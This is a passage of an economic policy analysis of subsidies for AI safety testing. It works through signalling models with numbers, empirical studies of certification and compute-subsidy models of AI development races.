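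Limiting the visible work is a poor substitute for taxing it. Suppose the government allowed each developer only one unit. If every developer did that unit, receivers would value them all at 7, which is 3 more than a weak developer gets by doing nothing. The unit costs a weak developer only 2, so all of them would do it. A strong and a weak developer would together spend 3, as much as the strong developer spent alone before the limit, and receivers could no longer tell them apart. A tax of 4 per unit would also bring the strong developer down to one unit, but the weak developer would do none, so the real cost would be 1.

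The case for a tax is stronger when many developers compete for one prize, such as a government contract that goes to whichever looks safest. Frankel and Kartik show that each competitor spends a larger share of its expected gain on signalling when there are more competitors. In their simplest case the share is (*N* − 1)/*N*, where *N* is the number of competitors, so each spends half of its expected gain when there are two and 80% when there are five. If the safety work has little value to outsiders, most of the prize is wasted.

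Strong developers would have good reason to oppose a tax. With the tax of 1, the strong developer is left with 6 after its costs, compared with 7 if it could not signal and receivers valued every developer the same. The prediction that the strong developer separates itself is also less secure under the tax, because both types would be better off if they all spent almost nothing on safety and receivers valued them at 7. D1 still selects the separating outcome, but Grossman and Perry's rival criterion would reject it.

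### When useful work runs out

The analysis so far has assumed that the strong developer can always do more. In practice, receivers may find extra work informative only up to a point. The scorecard for the White House commitments had 30 indicators, for example, so a company that met them all had nothing further to show on it. A pass-fail test sets an even lower limit.

Suppose receivers ignore any work beyond 3.5 units. Separation is then possible only if 6/(2 − *s*) is at most 3.5, which requires a subsidy *s* of at most 2/7, or about 0.286. At a subsidy of 0.5, the strong developer would need four units to deter imitation, but receivers would treat four units the same as 3.5.

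Reaching the ceiling costs a weak developer 1.5 × 3.5 = 5.25, which is less than the 6 it gains if receivers take it for strong, so some weak developers imitate. As more do so, receivers assign a lower value to developers at the ceiling. Imitating no longer benefits a weak developer once that value falls to 4 + 5.25 = 9.25. This happens when 87.5% of the developers at the ceiling are strong, which means that one in seven weak developers has joined the strong ones.

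D1 does not rule out this outcome. No developer can show more than 3.5 units. Showing slightly less would save a weak developer more than a strong one, so receivers would conclude that a developer that did so was weak. Cetemen and Ozdenoren likewise expect a cap on what workers can submit to lead to pooling at the cap.

With the ceiling, each pair of one strong and one weak developer still does four units of work on average, and the government still pays 2. But weak developers now do half a unit of that work, and it costs them twice as much as it would cost strong developers. The real cost therefore rises by 1.5 instead of 1, and *b* has to be above 2.1 for the subsidy to be better than no subsidy.

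The government can do better by stopping at 0.286. Raising the subsidy from there to 0.5 adds half a unit of work, all of it by weak developers. That half-unit costs 1 to produce, and the government pays out 1 more, which costs the economy 0.3. The increase is therefore worthwhile only if *b* is above 2.6. If *b* is 2, a subsidy of 0.286 raises welfare, and every increase beyond it loses some of that gain.

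This calculation leaves out two considerations that point in opposite directions. Receivers will now sometimes choose a weak developer by mistake, and if that puts a dangerous product into use, the threshold should be higher. But a weak developer's systems probably have more faults to find, so an hour of testing may prevent more harm there than at a strong developer. If so, *b* is higher for the work that the larger subsidy adds.

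The refund reaches the ceiling sooner, and separation fails once it passes one-seventh, or about 14%. With a 50% refund, five in seven weak developers imitate, and receivers assign a value of only 7.5 to a developer at the ceiling. The threshold for *b* rises from 1.3 to about 2.26, because weak developers do much of the extra work and the government pays half of their higher costs. Before choosing a generous refund, a government therefore needs some idea of how much more visible work developers could usefully do.

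### When the help favours the weak developer

Under both the fixed payment and the refund, an extra unit always costs the strong developer less than the weak one. Other kinds of help can reverse this, and *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* analyses one such case. It is about people who use AI to signal their ability, such as job applicants who write cover letters with it. AI companies appear only as sellers of the assistance, so applying the analysis to AI developers requires a further analogy.

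In that model, the assistant charges a membership fee and then reduces the effort each additional improvement to the letter takes. Less able applicants save more effort by using it, so they are willing to pay the fee at a lower letter quality than more able applicants are. Over some range of quality, the less able applicant therefore uses AI while the more able one still writes by hand. Within that range, making a letter slightly better takes the less able applicant less effort than it takes the more able one, so an employer who sees a slightly better letter has no reason to attribute it to ability.

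The same could happen with safety work if the government provided a testing toolkit. Suppose installing it takes staff time worth 1.5, after which a unit of work costs the strong developer 0.4 and the weak developer 0.5. The weak developer installs the toolkit if it plans to do at least one unit, because the first unit costs it 2 in total with or without the toolkit. The strong developer is already efficient, so it installs the toolkit only if it plans to do at least 2.5 units. Between 1 and 2.5 units, another unit costs the strong developer 1 and the weak developer only 0.5.

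The conditions in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* imply that both developers then do one unit and receivers value each of them at 7. If the strong developer did a little more, receivers would think it was a weak developer with the toolkit. To be recognised as strong, it would have to do more than ten units, because its cost advantage over the weak developer only returns to its one-unit level at ten. Ten units would cost it 5.5, which is 4.5 more than it spends now, and recognition would add only 3 to its value.

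This is worse than having no toolkit. Without the toolkit, a strong and a weak developer together produce three units at a cost of 3. With it, they produce only two units at the same cost, not counting anything the government spent on the toolkit, and receivers can't tell the developers apart.

The installation cost causes the problem by delaying the strong developer's use of the toolkit. If the government paid that cost too, both developers would use the toolkit from the first unit of work, and the strong one would again have the advantage at every level. The strong developer would do twelve units and the weak one none. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* finds something similar when at least two companies offer identical, already developed assistants. Competition can remove the membership fee and lower the price of use to cost, and signals then fully reveal ability. A single seller may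 make more profit by keeping the fee and serving the less able.

Separation can also be expensive. The strong developer would spend 4.8 on twelve units, compared with 3 without any toolkit. In one of the paper's numerical examples, improved assistants raise the output that able people must produce by 17% and the resources used for signalling by 3%, while employers learn no more than before. Welfare is lower once the cost of developing the improvements is counted.

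That conclusion depends on assuming that the output has no value except as a signal, which doesn't suit safety work. Nine more units of useful safety work could be well worth their cost. They would raise welfare if *b* were above about 0.42, counting the installation cost and the taxes to pay for it but not the cost of developing the toolkit.

Even losing the signal may be acceptable if the subsidy makes safety work cheap enough. Suppose the government pays for installation and receivers ignore anything beyond 3.5 units, as before. Reaching 3.5 units would cost a weak developer only 1.75, so every weak developer would do it and receivers would learn nothing. But each pair of developers would produce seven units instead of three. By the same accounting, welfare would rise if *b* were above about 1.01, before subtracting whatever is lost because receivers can no longer choose the safer developer.

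## Work out what a subsidy for safety testing does

In the spending model, a strong developer responds to cheaper imitation by doing more visible work. It can't do this when receivers see only whether a developer holds a certificate. Once a subsidy makes the certificate cheap enough for weak developers, they get certified too, and the strong ones can no longer distinguish themselves. A modest subsidy can therefore create a signal where there was none, but one large enough to bring in weak developers can destroy it.

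### From no certificates to a certificate for everyone

Suppose an outside laboratory tests a developer's system and issues a certificate once the developer has repaired the faults. Getting the certificate costs the strong developer 8 and the weak developer 12, because the weak one has more to repair. The laboratory is honest, so nobody gets the certificate without doing the work. The government pays a fixed sum *S* to every developer that obtains the certificate, and receivers know how much it pays. Half the developers are strong, and the values are still 10 for a strong developer, 4 for a weak one and 7 if receivers can't tell which it is.

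Without a subsidy, the certificate can add at most 6 to a developer's value but costs even the strong developer 8. So nobody certifies, and receivers value every developer at 7. The same holds for any subsidy below 2.

Separation is possible when the subsidy *S* is between 2 and 6. If only the strong developer certifies, receivers value a certified developer at 10 and an uncertified one at 4, a difference of 6. The strong developer is willing to certify if its net cost, 8 − *S*, is at most 6, so *S* must be at least 2. The weak developer stays out if its net cost, 12 − *S*, is at least 6, so *S* must be at most 6. *Insuring the Fallback* (2026) analyses a similar certificate for service providers whose staff may have to step in when an AI fails. It points out that two inequalities of this kind are necessary and sufficient for separation when the only choice is whether to certify. Because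 some developers certify and others don't, receivers never see an unexpected action, so no refinement is needed.

At the lower end of that range, however, it is also stable for nobody to certify. Receivers then value an uncertified developer at 7 instead of 4, so a certificate can add at most 3. If the subsidy is below 5, a strong developer's net cost is more than 3, so no developer wants to be the first to certify.

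When the subsidy is above 5, D1 rules out the outcome in which no developer certifies. Suppose the subsidy is 5.5 and one developer unexpectedly gets certified. A strong developer would pay 2.5 for the certificate after the subsidy, so it would gain if receivers then valued it at more than 9.5. A weak developer would pay 6.5 and would need a value above 13.5, but receivers value even a developer they know is strong at only 10. They therefore conclude that the certified developer is strong and value it at 10, which gives every strong developer a reason to certify.

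In a version of Spence's job market where workers either send the signal or don't, a separating and a pooling equilibrium both survive when the gap in pay lies between the two types' costs of sending it (*On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games*, 2026). In the certificate example, this condition holds for every subsidy from 2 to 6, and D1 eliminates the pooling outcome for subsidies between 5 and 6.

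When the subsidy *S* is above 6, a certificate costs a weak developer less than 6 and could raise its value by 6, so some weak developers imitate strong ones by certifying. If a share *x* of weak developers do so, a certificate adds 6/(1 + *x*) to a developer's value. The share rises until that gain equals the weak developer's net cost, 12 − *S*. With a subsidy of 7.5, the net cost is 4.5 and a third of weak developers certify. Receivers then know that three-quarters of certified developers are strong, so they value each at 8.5.

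At a subsidy of 9, a weak developer's net cost falls to 3. All developers certify, so receivers value a certified developer at 7, the same as if there were no certificates. A developer still needs a certificate, because under D1 receivers would assume that any developer without one is weak. Dropping the certificate would save a weak developer money, but a strong one would lose its profit on the subsidy.

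| Subsidy | Stable outcomes | What receivers learn from a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | Nobody certifies | – |
| 2 to 5 | Nobody certifies, or only the strong do | If anyone certifies, that the developer is strong |
| 5 to 6 | Only the strong certify | That the developer is strong |
| 6 to 9 | All the strong and some of the weak certify | That the developer is more likely to be strong |
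| 9 or more | Everyone certifies | Nothing |

Between 2 and 5, the outcome depends on what developers expect each other to do. At a subsidy of 3.5, for example, a certificate costs a strong developer 4.5. If two-thirds of strong developers have one, a quarter of the developers without one are strong. Receivers then value uncertified developers at 5.5, and a certificate adds 4.5, equal to its cost. If more strong developers certify, the rest are better off certifying too, while if fewer do, those with certificates are better off letting them lapse.

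If certificates have to be renewed, the government can therefore save money by starting with a subsidy just above 5 and cutting it to 3 once the strong developers have certified. The strong developers would keep renewing, because receivers would now think that any developer without a certificate was weak. The cut would save taxpayers just over 2 per strong developer at every renewal.

A strong developer gains from the subsidy only if it is above 5. At a subsidy of 3, it pays 5 for a value of 10 and is left with 5, which is less than the 7 it had when nobody certified. Weak developers end up with 4 at every subsidy from 5 to 9, whether or not they certify, which is 3 less than they had with no subsidy. A government that consults the industry about a testing subsidy should therefore expect weak developers to object and strong ones to give lukewarm support at best, unless the subsidy is generous.

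### Why a refund works less well here

A proportional refund was better value than a fixed payment in the spending model, but the ranking can reverse when there is a certificate. A refund between 25% and 50% allows a stable outcome in which only strong developers certify, but the outcome in which nobody certifies also remains stable until the refund exceeds 62.5%. At that rate the certificate costs a weak developer only 4.5, and a third of weak developers certify too, so no refund rate makes certification by the strong alone the only stable outcome.

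The reason is that a refund shrinks the difference between the two developers' costs. A fixed payment of any size leaves that difference at 4, whereas a 62.5% refund reduces it to 1.5. *Insuring the Fallback* makes a related point about providers that promise to pay damages. A competent provider has less damage to pay for, but that gives it a cost advantage only if it pays the damages itself or buys insurance priced on an inspection of the provider. If someone else pays regardless of competence, the promise costs competent and incompetent providers the same.

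### What the subsidy is worth

Suppose each test prevents 5 units of harm to outsiders, and identifying a weak developer is worth 10 because a receiver can then make a better decision. A hospital, for example, could choose a different supplier. As before, raising each unit of public money costs the economy 0.3.

With a subsidy of 5.5, only the strong developers test. Each test costs 8 and removes harm worth 5, a loss of 3. Half the developers are strong, so the average loss is 1.5 per developer. Receivers can now identify the weak half, and being able to do so is worth 5 per developer. The government pays out 2.75 per developer, and raising that money costs 0.83. The net gain is 2.68 per developer.

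| Subsidy | Who certifies | Harm removed minus cost of tests | Value of identifying weak developers | Cost of public funds | Total per developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5.5 | The strong | −1.5 | 5 | 0.83 | 2.68 |
| 7.5 | The strong and a third of the weak | −2.67 | 3.33 | 1.5 | −0.83 |
| 9 | Everyone | −5 | 0 | 2.7 | −7.7 |

The entire gain from a subsidy of 5.5 comes from the information the tests give receivers, since the tests cost more than the harm they remove. Larger subsidies do so badly because they lead weak developers to test too. Each weak developer that does so spends 12 to remove harm worth 5, and receivers can no longer tell that it is weak. At a subsidy of 9, the government pays for twice as many tests as at 5.5, and receivers learn nothing from them.

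Counting certificates would give the opposite impression. Raising the subsidy from 5.5 to 9 doubles the number of certified developers, and an official could truthfully report that every developer had passed an independent test.

The government won't know the costs of 8 and 12 precisely, and the range in which only the strong certify is narrow, so it should err on the low side. If it aims for 5.5 but pays 7.5, welfare falls from 2.68 to −0.83. If it pays 3.5 instead, the worst outcome is that nobody certifies, in which case the government pays nothing and welfare is zero. If the strong certify anyway, welfare is 2.98, slightly better than at 5.5. A 62.5% refund, the smallest that ensures somebody certifies, gives welfare of about −0.46.

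The gain at 5.5 would remain even if the value of the information were a fairly large amount lower. It disappears only if identifying a weak developer is worth less than 4.65. But that value depends on what receivers would do without the certificate. If hospitals already tested every system themselves before buying, they would learn little from the certificate.

### When it is better to test everyone

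Now suppose a test removes harm worth 20 and identifying a weak developer is worth only 1. An example might be a security test that finds gaps thieves could use to steal a model. Outsiders benefit when the developer closes those gaps, whether or not they learn which developer had more of them.

With a subsidy of 5.5, only strong developers certify, and welfare rises by 5.68 per developer. With a subsidy of 9, everyone certifies. The tests then yield 12 for each strong developer and 8 for each weak one, or 10 on average. Public funds cost 2.7, so welfare rises by 7.3 per developer. This pooling outcome is better than the one under the smaller subsidy, even though receivers learn nothing from the certificate.

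Strong developers are tested under either subsidy. The larger subsidy gets weak developers tested too, so for each one society spends another 12 on a test and loses the value of identifying it. The government also pays more to both types, and raising that money costs another 3.75 per weak developer. Universal testing is therefore better if the harm removed by testing a weak developer exceeds 15.75 plus the value of identifying it. That threshold is 16.75 when identification is worth 1 and 25.75 when it is worth 10.

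This choice doesn't depend on how much harm the test removes at strong developers. That strengthens the case for universal testing, because weak developers' systems probably have more faults to find. It also means that a pilot programme that attracts only strong developers can't show whether extending it would be worthwhile.

*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* reaches a similar conclusion. In its model, AI assistance raises welfare if the resources it saves exceed its development cost plus what receivers lose by judging people less accurately. This condition can hold under pooling and fail under full separation. But pooling helps in that model only because people spend less on signals, whereas in the certificate example it helps because of the repairs.

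There are two reasons to be cautious about a subsidy of 9. First, it pays strong developers 1 more than their tests cost, when they would have certified for much less. A tax on uncertified developers or free government testing might get weak developers to certify at lower public expense. Second, the calculation assumes that receivers know every developer can now afford the certificate. If customers still treat it as proof of a strong developer, they may rely on weak developers for uses where they shouldn't, and the resulting harm would have to be subtracted from the 7.3.

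The depth of the test matters more when its main purpose is to find faults. In Celik and Strausz (2026), a certifier can produce information by getting sellers to reveal what they already know about their products or by collecting new data. They show that a monopoly certifier maximises its profit by doing as much as possible of the first and restricting the second, because new data makes it more expensive to get sellers to reveal what they know. Their model does not include repairs. Still, if a developer can repair only the faults somebody finds, a commercial certifier that chooses its own tests might sort developers well but find too few of the faults that neither it nor the developer knew about.

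### Paying for tests that few people can read

The analysis so far assumes that every receiver understands the certificate. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) drops that assumption. The preprint, posted in March, has not been peer reviewed. A credence good is one whose quality buyers can't judge even after using it, such as a car repair. AI is partly a credence good because a user may never notice an invented citation in a fluent answer.

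In their model, two firms each choose between an ordinary AI model and a more reliable one. The reliable model makes fewer errors, but it is slower, costs more to run and requires an upfront investment. A firm that offers it can buy certification, which is always truthful. Only some users can understand the certification, and their share rises as the firm buys more of it. The two firms then compete on price.

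Users who don't understand the certification see only the price and the slower answers. If they use the reliable model anyway, they still benefit from its fewer errors. Welfare includes this benefit, but a firm deciding whether to offer the model considers only the benefit to users who recognise its reliability. When the upfront investment falls within a certain range, the only equilibrium without randomising is for both firms to offer the ordinary model, although welfare would be higher if one of them offered the reliable one. Zhang and colleagues call this a quality trap.

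In their formulas, suppose greater reliability is worth 4 to each user, the delay costs each user 1, and the firm's running cost per user is 1 higher. The reliable model is then worth 2 more per user than the ordinary one. But even before paying for certification and the upfront investment, a firm that switches earns more only if over half of users recognise the benefit. If 30% do, the benefit raises what users will pay by only 1.2 on average, which is less than the combined 2 from the delay and the higher running cost.

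Suppose the upfront investment is 0.05, each unit of certification teaches another 10% of users to recognise the benefit, and *x* units cost *x*²/2. Users' attachment to one firm or the other lets each firm earn 0.50 when both offer the ordinary model. If one firm offered the reliable model, welfare would rise by about 0.68 per user, but that firm would earn only 0.22. The table compares ways to change the firm's decision.

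| Policy | What a firm earns by offering the reliable model first |
|---|---|
| No policy | 0.22 |
| The government pays 90% of the cost of certification | 0.28 |
| 60% of users recognise reliability from the start | 0.60 |
| Each unit of certification teaches 50% of users instead of 10% | 0.43 |
| The same, and the government pays 20% of the cost of certification | 0.56 |

The first firm switches only if it can earn more than 0.50. A 20% subsidy is enough when certification is easy to understand, but when it is hard to understand, even 90% is too little, and the government would have to pay about 97%. In the limiting case where users learn nothing from certification, the formula implies that a firm would buy none at any price.

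These numbers are invented, and different ones would make the test subsidy look better or worse, but the interaction between the two policies holds more generally. A subsidy makes certification cheaper, but the firm earns a return on certification only through users who can understand the result. Zhang and colleagues suggest common benchmarks, a shared classification of failures and clearer model cards (standard summaries of a model's performance and limits). They also see a large role for publicly funded comparisons of competing models.

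In their model, unlike in the certificate model, firms choose their quality and have no hidden type. The trap is therefore that firms fail to invest in reliability, rather than that strong developers can't be told from weak ones. But limited understanding also causes harm in the certificate model.

Suppose only half the receivers can read the certificate and the rest value every developer at 7. If only strong developers certify, the certificate is worth 3 on average instead of 6. The range of subsidies that makes this outcome possible rises from 2–6 to 5–9, and the subsidy must exceed 6.5 to make it the only stable outcome. If the government pays 7, welfare per developer is about −0.05 instead of 2.68. Making the certificate readable to everyone would be worth 2.73 per developer, so the government could spend up to 2.1 per developer on it before the total cost, including the cost of raising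 the money, exceeded the gain.

Whether the government should pay for tests or for help interpreting them depends on who receives the results. A regulator, or a bank with its own technical staff, may already be able to read a long test report, in which case the main obstacle is the price of the test. If the receivers are small businesses or the public, the government should first find out whether they can interpret the results that developers already publish. If they can't, more tests will mostly produce more documents that they don't use, except when a test is worth doing for the repairs it leads to alone.

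### Evidence from watermelons, farms and factories

Nobody appears to have tested subsidised certification on AI developers. In the closest experiment, *Melons as Lemons* (Bai, 2025) studied 60 watermelon sellers in 60 local markets in Shijiazhuang, China. It subsidised a label that sellers applied to their own fruit, not a certificate from an inspector. Sellers could judge a melon's sweetness better than their customers could, but each sold a single unsorted pile at one price.

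Bai had the sellers sort their melons into a premium pile and a normal pile for two weeks, after which they could stop. She randomly assigned the sellers to three groups. One group got free stickers that said "premium watermelon" for the premium pile, another had the same words laser-cut into the rind, and the third got no label. A laser machine cost about $8,000. The sellers chose which melons to label, and customers did not know that the labelling was free. The experiment lasted eight weeks in the summer of 2014.

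Sellers without labels soon went back to a single pile. Those with laser labels offered sweeter melons and earned 30–40% more in sales profits than the unlabelled group, before counting the effort of finding better fruit. Sellers with stickers earned no more than the unlabelled group. Consumers in an earlier survey of 300 were willing to pay 23% more for laser-labelled melons but only 4.5% more for melons with stickers, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Of those surveyed, 78% considered the laser label more credible because it was expensive and hard for sellers of poor fruit to forge.

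Half the sellers in each group could also earn a weekly bonus, about a day's profit, if their premium melons passed two random sweetness checks. The bonus raised quality in both labelled groups. When Bai withdrew it after six weeks, quality stayed high among sellers with laser labels but seemed to fall among those with stickers. This is some evidence that a temporary subsidy can start a reputation that sustains itself if customers believe the signal. In a 2016 version of the study, Bai concluded that subsidising sellers while they built a reputation could improve welfare.

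The effect ended after the free labels did, though. A year later, Bai's team found 57 of the sellers, and none still offered a separate premium pile. At the profits they had earned, sellers would have needed almost 12 years to pay for a laser machine. In the certificate model, a government can cut the subsidy after a successful start, but only as long as strong developers still find the certificate worth its price. After the experiment, the price the watermelon sellers faced was far more than the label was worth to them.

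A similar subsidy for AI would probably do less, for two reasons. First, Bai's customers thought the laser label was expensive, whereas people judging an AI developer would know about a public subsidy and adjust their beliefs. Bai warns that if a third party rented out the technology for less than the premium on sweet melons, sellers of bland ones would buy labels too and the signal would become worthless. Second, Bai's customers could taste the melon at home and punish a seller who had mislabelled it, whereas many users of AI never find out that an answer was wrong.

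Evidence on actual certificates is weaker. Thailand certifies farms for good agricultural practice (GAP) for free. *Do GAP farmers do better than non-GAP farmers?* (Montano, Nawata and Panichsakpatana, 2016) found that certified farmers had better access to export markets but managed pesticides no differently from uncertified ones. If the certificate didn't change what farmers did, it rewarded them without removing the harm that mattered to consumers. But the comparison can't rule out that certified farmers would have used pesticides less carefully without the programme.

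The evidence is more favourable for ISO 14001, an international standard for how organisations manage their environmental impact. *Is ISO 14001 a gateway to more advanced voluntary action* (2010) used data on Japanese facilities and estimated that certified ones were 40% more likely to assess their suppliers' environmental performance and 50% more likely to require specific environmental practices from them. Government programmes that encouraged facilities to adopt environmental management systems indirectly promoted these practices. But the study measured what facilities asked of their suppliers, not how much anyone polluted, so we can't use it to estimate the value of the harm removed, which a welfare calculation needs.

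All of this assumes the certifier is honest. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets with Externalities* studied vehicle inspections in Chile, where private companies check cars for safety and emissions. Misreporting appeared as soon as inspectors had to compete for customers. Drivers had little reason to object, because much of the harm from a faulty car falls on other people.

The same behaviour would undermine a carefully chosen testing subsidy. Suppose competing laboratories let weak developers skip some repairs, cutting the cost of their certificate from 12 to 9. With a subsidy of 5.5, they would pay 3.5, and five in seven of them would certify. A subsidy between 2 and 3 could lead only strong developers to certify, but an outcome in which no one certifies would also be stable.

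Giving each area of Chile a single inspector reduced approval rates without making the service worse, and companies still competed for the right to be that inspector. A government could appoint a single laboratory to test AI in the same way. It would then have to specify how thorough the tests must be, because Celik and Strausz's result suggests that a monopoly certifier would otherwise collect too little new data.

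## Check how cheaper compute changes the race between developers

A developer can spend a testing subsidy only on tests, but it can use subsidised compute either to search a model for dangerous behaviour or to train a more powerful one. A general compute subsidy therefore changes how hard developers race each other, even if outsiders learn nothing new about any of them. A government that wants to use compute to encourage safety work should work out the subsidy's effect on the race before its effect on the signal.

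### Safety, performance and the prize

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager's *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* models developers competing for a single prize. Each developer buys compute at a price the government can influence and divides it between safety and performance (how capable its system is).

Performance equals *B* times performance compute raised to the power β. *B* is the developer's productivity, and β measures how well performance scales. If β is 0.5, quadrupling performance compute doubles performance.

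The odds that a developer avoids a disaster equal *A* times safety compute raised to the power α, divided by performance raised to the power θ. *A* and α have the same roles for safety as *B* and β have for performance. θ measures how much harder safety becomes as systems become more capable. If θ is 0, more capable systems are no harder to make safe. If it is 1, doubling performance halves the odds of avoiding a disaster, and if it is 2, it cuts them to a quarter. θ may be low where only safe products sell, as with self-driving cars.

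Odds of 9 to 1 mean a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster. In the main version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster. If two developers each have a 90% chance of avoiding one, the chance that neither causes one is 81%. In another version, only the winner of the race can cause a disaster.

A developer's chance of winning is its share of all developers' total performance. Its payoff is the chance that nobody causes a disaster times its chance of winning a prize worth 1, minus its expected loss from a disaster, minus its spending on compute. Suppose two equal developers are each 90% safe and would each lose 0.5 in a disaster. The chance of no disaster is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so each developer expects 0.81 × 0.5 − 0.19 × 0.5 = 0.31 before paying for compute.

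Each developer's best choice depends on its rival's, and the model has no general formula for the resulting equilibrium, so the paper finds equilibria by computer. The program starts from a guess and repeatedly calculates each developer's best reply to the other's last choice until neither changes. The paper then checks each of its four claims at many combinations of parameter values, so the claims are well tested within the model but not proven.

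### A lower price for everyone

The first claim is that when developers are identical, cheaper compute makes a disaster more likely if θ is above α/β and less likely if θ is below it. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, as in the paper's illustration, and a developer quadruples all its compute. Its performance doubles. The extra safety compute would double its odds of avoiding a disaster, but the higher performance divides them by 2^θ. If θ is 1, the two effects cancel. If θ is 2, odds of 9 to 1 fall to 4.5 to 1, so the chance of avoiding a disaster drops from 90% to 82%.

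That calculation assumes the developer keeps the same split between safety and performance. In equilibrium, developers adjust the split, which makes the effect smaller. The table shows solutions to the model's equations for two identical developers when the price of compute halves. In every row, the chance that neither causes a disaster is 81% before the price falls, and each developer loses 0.5 if a disaster occurs.

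| θ | Change in performance compute | Change in safety compute | Chance of no disaster after the price halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +109% | +66% | 84.8% |
| 1 | +100% | +100% | 81.0% |
| 2 | +53% | +109% | 80.0% |

When θ is 2, the developers more than double their safety compute and increase their performance compute by only half, yet a disaster becomes slightly more likely. An official who judged the subsidy by safety compute would therefore wrongly conclude that it had worked. The share of compute that goes to safety is no better as a measure, because it falls in the first row, where the systems become safer, and rises in the last, where they become more dangerous.

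So the case for cheap compute depends on θ, and the evidence on θ is limited. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* cites experiments in which language models' helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates as the models grew. The results are mildly encouraging about the models of 2022, but they can't show how hard it will be to make much more capable systems safe.

### A discount for one developer

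The second claim is that the government can make a disaster as unlikely as it wants by giving one developer a large enough discount on compute, provided a disaster would leave developers worse off. Once its rivals can no longer compete, the favoured developer can stop pursuing performance and use its cheap compute for safety.

The discount has to be very large to make disaster less likely, though. When θ is 2 and only one of the two developers gets the discount, halving the price of compute lowers the chance of avoiding disaster from 81.0% to 80.6%. The chance returns to 81% only when the discount reaches about 90%, and it rises to about 82% with a 97% discount. At that point the favoured developer uses 93% of its compute for safety, as the claim predicts, but the government is paying about 1.45 for compute in a race whose prize is worth 1. The figures depend on the parameters, but a government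 with a modest budget shouldn't expect a small subsidy to bring a smaller version of the benefits of an enormous one.

The claim also assumes that the prize is fixed. If a more capable system is worth more even without a rival, the favoured developer still has a reason to pursue performance, and the result no longer strictly holds.

If the government can afford only a moderate discount on compute, it has to choose who gets it. The third claim covers this choice when some developers are more productive than others at raising performance. In the paper's illustration, one developer is twice as productive as the other, and the subsidised developer pays half price. If safety gets moderately harder to achieve as performance rises, subsidising the more productive developer is best. The discount widens its lead, which eases the pressure on it and lets it invest more in safety, whereas subsidising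 the less productive developer would make the race closer. If safety gets much harder to achieve as performance rises, subsidising neither developer is best.

When θ is low, the advice can reverse. Both developers are then willing to invest in safety, but a wider gap between them pushes the one behind to cut corners. If any developer can cause a disaster, it is better to help the less productive one. If only the winner can cause one, it is still better to help the more productive developer unless θ is −1 or lower, which happens only when performance makes safety much easier.

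The fourth claim is about subsidising the more cautious developer, which in the model is the one that believes safety is harder to achieve. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the cautious developer is better when its rival thinks safety is trivially easy. When their beliefs differ only somewhat, it may be better to subsidise the less cautious developer, because it would sacrifice more safety to catch up if it fell behind. If any developer can cause a disaster, subsidising the cautious one is not always better, even when their beliefs are far apart.

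The paper also analyses a version in which caution means expecting to lose more in a disaster. Under many parameter values, subsidising the less cautious developer is again better. The most trusted developer is therefore not necessarily the one that should get cheap compute.

### Whether people who fall behind take more risks

These claims assume that developers who fall behind cut corners. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. The 338 participants, recruited online, were matched in pairs, and each played a company developing a technology.

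In every round, each participant chose safe or unsafe development. Safe development moved them forward one step. Unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of ending the game. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, but might then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the task. The risk of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds the winner had played unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the treatment. In the 60% treatment, for example, a winner who had played unsafe half the time faced a 30% risk.

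Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two hypotheses, and the data supported neither. Participants behaved no more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and a separate measure of their attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The researchers added the 10% treatment later.

The evidence on falling behind comes from exploratory analysis. The clearest pattern was that participants copied their rivals. Among participants who had just played safe and were level with their rival, the odds of playing unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe. When both had just played safe, each step ahead reduced the odds of playing unsafe by about a quarter, but that estimate was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). Being ahead didn't seem to make participants safer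 if they had just played unsafe.

The title therefore overstates the evidence. The experiment gives decent evidence that unsafe behaviour spreads from one competitor to the other, and weaker evidence that falling behind causes it. Each participant also risked only their own earnings, whereas an AI disaster would hurt rivals and bystanders. Every pair faced the same competitive pressure, and nobody received a subsidy. The result still gives some reason to worry about a discount that puts one developer slightly ahead, because if its rival responds by working less carefully, the favoured developer may do the same.

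### How many developers are in the race

In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, the effect of a price cut for identical developers depends on the technology. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that it depends on how many firms are competing. In its model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely.

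When more firms split the same total resources, they put a larger share into speed and the risk rises. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though building AGI has a negative expected value for the firm that succeeds.

Suppose, for example, that AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it, a catastrophe costs every firm 20, and the chance of a catastrophe is 40%. Winning is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If a rival wins, the firm gets no prize but still bears the expected loss of 8. The firm would rather nobody built AGI, but if somebody is going to, it would rather build it first. Dziuda gives the same explanation in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works.

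Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes a catastrophe less likely once AGI arrives if the number of firms is below the critical number, and more likely if it is above. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources can help when there are few competitors because firms can then invest in safety as well as capability. With many firms, competition leads them to put the extra resources into speed. Dziuda suggests that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain.

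A government can't tell which side of the cutoff it is on just by counting firms. In the example, lowering the chance of a catastrophe from 40% to 30% raises the value of winning from −2 to 1. The cutoff therefore depends on what firms expect to gain from AGI and lose in a catastrophe, and firms disagree about both.

In both models, a developer under less competitive pressure spends more on safety, and making compute cheaper for everyone sometimes helps and sometimes harms. But their predictions can differ for a particular market. If there are only two developers and safety becomes much harder as systems improve, *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* predicts that cheaper compute raises the risk. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model may well predict that it lowers the risk, because two firms may be few enough.

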